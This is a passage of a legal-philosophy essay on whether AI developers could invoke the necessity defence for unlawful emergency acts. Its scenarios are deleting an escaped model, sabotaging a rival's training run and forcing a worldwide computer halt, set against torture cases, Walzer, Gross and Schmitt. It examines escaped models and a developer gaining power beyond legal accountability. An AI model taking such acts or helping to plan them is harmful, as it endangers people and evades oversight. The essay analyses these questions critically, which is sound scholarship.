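On some accounts of justification, it makes no difference who decides, so a private company could be justified as easily as a government. Paul Robinson holds that an act is justified if it prevents more harm than it causes. George Fletcher and John Gardner think the person must also have acted for the right reasons. Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, describes a thief who stole a bag for profit, found a bomb in it and turned it in to the police. Robinson would call the theft justified even though the thief had no idea he was saving anyone, but Fletcher and Gardner would not.

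Thorburn objects that good reasons alone do not justify an act in criminal law. A police officer who searches a house without a warrant usually acts unlawfully, even if a judge would have granted one. A prison official who punishes an offender before the court has passed sentence is a vigilante, even if the court later picks the same punishment. Thorburn concludes that every justification depends on a decision by someone with the authority to make it, and that ordinary citizens have that authority only when the matter is urgent and no official is available. They then act as temporary public officials.

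On this account, a court reviews the citizen's decision much as it would review a government agency's. It asks whether the citizen had the authority to decide and decided reasonably on the facts available, rather than deciding the matter afresh. Judges would therefore have to give some weight to a developer's judgment about AI, which seems generous to the developer. But a developer that had months to call the government would have had no authority to decide. Thorburn also compares these citizens to trustees and others who manage people's affairs, who may not use their position to benefit themselves. A developer that disabled its main competitor's training run would have an obvious conflict of interest.

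Gardner (2010), in *Justification under Authority*, accepts part of this for police officers, who exercise a legal power when they arrest someone. But he argues that people who defend themselves are only using a permission that everyone has. The court decides whether their force was necessary and proportionate, and it owes their assessment no deference. He also argues that they do not stand in for the police, because in the common law police powers are extensions of ordinary people's rights.

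Gardner's examples are self-defense and arrest, but his disagreement with Thorburn also matters for necessity. Suppose a developer consults outside experts and follows a careful procedure, but still acts on a wrong conclusion about a competitor's model. Thorburn could call the act justified because the developer decided reasonably, while Gardner would at most excuse it. American necessity law falls between these positions, since courts weigh the harms for themselves but often accept a reasonable mistake about the facts.

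Both accounts leave the final decision to a court. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, doubted that courts could make that decision in a true emergency. He wrote in *Political Theology* (1922) that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, a situation so extreme that the ordinary law no longer applies. He thought no rule could determine in advance when such a situation existed, so whoever decided stood above the rules.

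The hiker claims much less than that. She relies on a defense that is already part of the law rather than suspending the law of burglary, and the court can punish her if it disagrees. A developer that pleads necessity submits its decision to a court in the same way, but the court can decide only what happens to the developer. It cannot bring back people who died in a worldwide halt, and it can enforce its verdict only against a defendant weaker than the state.

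### Whether necessity can be a policy

A company that prepares for years to break the law would like to know beforehand that it can rely on the necessity defense. Israel's government wanted a similar assurance for its interrogators. In the 1990s, written directives at the General Security Service, Israel's internal security agency, allowed interrogators to use physical force on terrorism suspects when lives were at stake. Interrogators violently shook suspects, one of whom died afterwards. They also tied suspects to low, tilted chairs for hours with sacks over their heads and loud music playing.

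The government defended the directives with the example of a ticking bomb. A suspect knows where the bomb is, and many people will die unless he talks. The government reasoned that an interrogator who used force would have the necessity defense, that the force would therefore be lawful, and that his superiors could therefore instruct him in advance on when to use it.

The Supreme Court of Israel's *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999) held that necessity can protect a person from conviction after the act but cannot authorize the act in advance. The court was prepared to assume that an interrogator on trial could plead necessity, even if the bomb was set to explode weeks later, provided that the danger was certain and nothing else could prevent it. But President Barak described necessity as "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event", which makes it unsuitable as a basis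 for general rules. If the state wanted its interrogators to use force, the legislature would have to pass a law permitting it. The court declared the interrogation practices unlawful but left each interrogator free to plead necessity if prosecuted.

The distinction has been hard to maintain. Less than two months later, the attorney general published guidance on when he would consider not prosecuting interrogators, and the agency wrote internal rules on how they should consult their superiors. In September 2012, the agency interrogated Firas Tbeish, whom it suspected of knowing where Hamas had hidden weapons. He said interrogators beat him and bent him backward over a chair. The interrogators admitted using "special means" but denied most of his account. Tbeish and a human rights group argued that the consultation rules let officials authorize torture in advance, as the old directives had.

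In the Supreme Court of Israel's *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), three judges disagreed because they distinguished general instructions from advice given during a particular interrogation, and thought that senior officials would restrain the interrogators. Justice Mintz conceded that the opposing argument "has its attraction". The argument has force because an interrogator who knows whom to call, what to write down and when prosecutors will probably drop the case has much of the protection that a formal policy would give him.

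Suppose an AI company spends five years preparing a pivotal act. It hires a team, rehearses the plan, and has its board resolve to carry it out if a competitor's models become dangerous enough. Under the Israeli court's reasoning, the board's resolution would give no one legal authority to act. Each engineer who carried out the plan would need a defense based on the facts at the time, and could not rely on having followed company policy. The comparison is imperfect, since the court was concerned with the limits of government power and a company needs no statute to write a plan. But the company's position is arguably weaker, because it has no public powers.

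The planning would not automatically defeat the defense. The court held that an interrogator's lack of authority did not stop him from pleading necessity. But if the hiker packed a crowbar because she knew the cabins on the mountain were locked, a jury would want to know why she had not packed a tent. Prosecutors would similarly argue that the company could have asked for a law during its five years of preparation.

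It would still be a mistake to punish all planning, because a developer that had worked out how to remove an escaped model without crashing a hospital's computers would do less harm than one that improvised. A good plan for removing the model might name the officials and computer owners to contact first and require a record of every decision. Such a plan would resemble the consultation rules in *Tbeish* and would help the developer show that it took care. A standing plan for a worldwide halt would be more like the directives the court struck down in 1999, because it would set a general policy for a danger the company had long foreseen.

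Preparation can also be a crime in itself. If the company broke into a competitor's systems in 2027 so that it could disable them in 2030, it would need to show that there was an emergency in 2027. In the United States, an agreement to commit a crime can be a conspiracy before anyone carries it out, even if the plan depends on a future event. The directors could therefore be guilty of conspiracy years before the danger they feared arose.

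### A conviction without much punishment

A German case shows that a court can condemn an emergency act and still punish the person who committed it leniently. On September 27, 2002, Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, killed eleven-year-old Jakob von Metzler in Frankfurt and then demanded a million euros from the boy's parents. Police arrested Gäfgen three days later, after he had collected the ransom. They did not know that Jakob was dead, and Gäfgen claimed that other people were holding the boy.

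According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), early on October 1 Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with considerable pain and to inflict it if necessary. Daschner's department heads had repeatedly opposed this. About ten minutes after the threat, Gäfgen revealed where the body was. In a note for the police file that day, Daschner recorded his order and explained that he had wanted to save the boy's life.

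Daschner told the court that he "wanted and had to save Jakob's life", DW reported, but in December 2004 the Frankfurt court convicted him of coercion. Although the charge carried at least six months in prison, he received only a suspended fine of €10,800, according to DW's *Police Chief Fined in Torture Case* (2004). The court set a fine of €3,600 for the officer who had made the threat. *Völkerrechtliche Implikationen des Falls Daschner*, an article on the case's implications in international law, explains that Daschner's sentence was formally a warning, which did not count as a previous conviction.

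The Frankfurt court upheld the ban on torture while recognizing that Daschner had acted for the boy's sake and hidden nothing. This seems a reasonable compromise, but a prohibition is weaker if people know they will be punished lightly for breaking it. The European Court's Grand Chamber later found the officers' punishment disproportionately light and Germany's redress to Gäfgen inadequate, according to REDRESS's *Gäfgen v Germany (third party intervention)*.

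Daschner faced an absolute prohibition, because human rights treaties allow no exception for torture even to save a life. The laws against damaging computers are not absolute, so a court would have less reason to convict a developer just to uphold the principle. In the worldwide-halt case, however, the developer would have killed people, and the kind of leniency Daschner received would probably be unavailable. A German court can give a warning like his only where it would otherwise impose a fairly small fine, and the penalty for intentional killing is prison.

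### Acting rightly and still owing a penalty

Some people think Daschner did the right thing and that the court was also right to convict him. The philosopher Michael Walzer's "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973) explains how both could be true. Walzer imagines a politician who must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel leader. The rebel probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city, and the bombs will go off within a day. The politician gives the order although he believes torture is wrong.

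Walzer thinks that a good politician may have to do this, but that he is guilty afterward. Regret is not enough, because it demands little of him and nobody else can verify it. Walzer takes his model from Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose characters plan to kill a Russian grand duke and accept that they must be executed for it. A penalty confirms that the rule still holds and makes it harder for the next politician to decide he is exempt.

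The obvious objection to Walzer's view is that sending the politician to prison is unjust if he should have given the order. A defender of Walzer could compare the penalty to the hiker's debt for the lock, but paying that debt only restores the owner's loss, while punishment also condemns the person who acted. Walzer's view therefore requires that an act can be right on balance and still deserve condemnation. The Model Penal Code rejects this by acquitting anyone whose act was justified.

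Walzer worried that nobody would punish a politician who broke moral rules for the state's benefit. A developer would be breaking ordinary criminal laws, so prosecutors and courts would be ready to punish it. On Walzer's view, directors who had prevented a catastrophe should confess and accept a sentence. Their willingness to do so would also test their sincerity, since people who would save billions of lives only if they were guaranteed an acquittal may not believe their own forecast. But it would be poor evidence that the forecast was right, because a deluded director might accept prison just as willingly.

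### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, turned a similar idea into a proposal for governments in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He worried that when lawmakers or judges stretch the law to cover an emergency, the new powers outlast the emergency. He proposed that officials who see no lawful way to meet a grave danger should break the law, admit it publicly and ask the public to approve what they did. The public could do so through its representatives, or refuse and leave the officials to face punishment.

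Gross wants officials to be unsure whether they will get approval, because the risk makes them less willing to break the law. The proposal also depends on candor, since the public cannot judge an act that officials conceal. In *Models of extra-legality*, Gross and Ní Aoláin (2009) distinguish the proposal from political realism, the school of international relations that puts a state's interests first. Under Gross's proposal, the law still binds the officials, and they have broken it.

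Abraham Lincoln did something like this at the start of the American Civil War. In the spring of 1861, while Congress was out of session, he enlarged the army and navy without its authorization. In July he told Congress that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", because they seemed a public necessity, and that he trusted it to ratify them. Congress ratified them the following month.

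The idea goes back to John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argued that rulers had a power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law. One of his examples was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, as John Geary did in San Francisco. Locke saw that rulers could abuse this power, but he thought no judge on earth could settle a dispute between a ruler and the people over whether the ruler had used it for their good. He thought the people's last resort was resistance.

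The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus objects that Gross concedes too much to Schmitt. If officials may act outside the law in an emergency, judges have no legal standard for controlling what they do. Dyzenhaus would rather have legislatures and courts design emergency powers that remain under legal supervision. Gross could answer that he wants officials to face the ordinary law afterward, so they remain subject to it. But this answer depends on the public being willing to refuse approval, and people who have just survived a disaster, or think they have, may approve almost anything.

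Dyzenhaus's approach seems more promising for AI. A legislature could let a developer apply to a judge at any hour for permission to delete an escaped model, with officials supervising the deletion. The developer would then seldom need to break the law. If it broke the law without applying first, it would find necessity harder to plead, because lawmakers would have provided for the situation.

### Prosecutors, juries, judges and pardons

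Even without a special procedure for ratification, several people in an ordinary criminal case can show mercy. Prosecutors can decline to bring charges. American prosecutors often offer companies a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the company typically admits the facts, pays a penalty and accepts conditions such as outside monitoring. If the company keeps its promises, prosecutors drop the charges. In the escaped-model case, such an agreement could be sensible for a developer that reported itself, compensated the computers' owners and agreed to improve its security.

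Prosecutors can also publish their criteria, as Israel's attorney general did. He listed the immediacy of the need, the seriousness of the danger, the alternatives, whether senior officials had approved the act and how well the interrogators had documented it. Published criteria make decisions more consistent, but people can also learn from them how to break the law without facing trial, and Gross's proposal relies on people not knowing that.

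A jury can acquit a defendant even when the law requires a conviction. In 1985 an English jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship, even though the judge had told jurors that Ponting had no legal defense. Jurors might do the same for a developer they regarded as a hero. But whom jurors acquit depends on their sympathies as much as on justice, and all-white juries in the American South acquitted white men who had murdered Black people. American judges also usually refuse to tell jurors that they can acquit in this way.

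A judge who must accept a conviction can often pass a light sentence, as the Frankfurt court did for Daschner and the San Francisco court did for Wynd Kaufmyn. This is easier with computer crimes than with murder, for which many legal systems fix the sentence. In *Dudley and Stephens*, the judges had to impose the death sentence, and only the Crown could show mercy.

A pardon can go further and cancel the punishment. The US president can pardon federal crimes even before anyone files charges, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon in 1974. Companies can also receive pardons. In March 2025, President Trump pardoned the company that runs the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. But a president cannot pardon a crime before someone commits it, so a developer could not obtain a pardon as part of its plan. Presidential pardons also don't cover crimes under state or foreign law, so after a worldwide halt,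 the developer's directors might be safe from federal prosecution and still face murder charges in any country where someone had died.

These forms of mercy are more flexible than the necessity defense. If a court accepts the defense, other developers may rely on its decision, whereas a pardon or a light sentence benefits one defendant and leaves the prohibition in place. Either can also reflect the defendant's good motives even when the danger was not imminent or a lawful alternative existed. But mercy is less predictable, and a company with influential friends may get more than it deserves.

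### When the lawbreaker is a company

Gross wrote about public officials, and his proposal is much less appealing when applied to a company. Officials hold power on the public's behalf. Voters can remove them, legislators can question them, and they have sworn to uphold the law they are breaking. An AI company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders, who may have profited from the crime. The unilateralist's curse is also a greater danger when several companies can act on their own judgment than when one government can.

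Candor would be harder for a company as well. Lawyers normally advise clients who may have committed a crime to say as little as possible. Directors who confessed immediately would give prosecutors evidence and invite lawsuits from everyone they had harmed. A company that could not risk announcing a worldwide halt beforehand could still confess as soon as the halt was over, as Daschner recorded his order the same day. The American rule that escaped prisoners must surrender once they are out of danger also supports prompt confession.

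It is also unclear whose approval the company should seek. Congress could ratify Lincoln's measures because it represented the country in whose name he had acted. No legislature represents everyone a worldwide halt would affect. Even if American voters approved of the halt, a family in India whose father had died in a hospital without working computers would have no reason to consider the matter settled. In the rival-run case, an American court could judge a dispute between two American companies. Even then, a popular vote in the developer's favor would not compensate the competitor for its losses.

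Neither uncertainty about punishment nor the threat of bankruptcy would discourage directors who sincerely expected human extinction. They would hesitate only if they doubted their own forecast.

The most serious problem is that the act might put the company beyond punishment. After a worldwide halt, the company might control the only advanced AI systems still running. Governments could depend on it to restart their hospitals, banks and power grids, and it might be able to disable their computers again. Prosecutors could then be afraid to charge it, and jurors to convict it. If legislators approved the halt under those conditions, nobody could tell whether they agreed or had given in. The company would then be close to Schmitt's sovereign, even if its directors had sincerely promised to stand trial.

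This danger is much smaller in the other two cases. A developer that deletes copies of its own model gains no power over the police. One that disables a single competitor's training run may gain a valuable lead, but a court can still fine it, imprison its directors and order it to give up the advantage. Either developer's promise to answer for the act is therefore believable.

In the worldwide-halt case, the developer could make the same promise believable only by giving up its advantage. It might arrange for its own systems to shut down along with everyone else's, or for several governments to take control of them at once. The developer might object that it had to keep control to prevent the catastrophe, because governments would restart the race. If that were true, no trial could hold it to account while the danger lasted, because it would have to stay more powerful than the courts.
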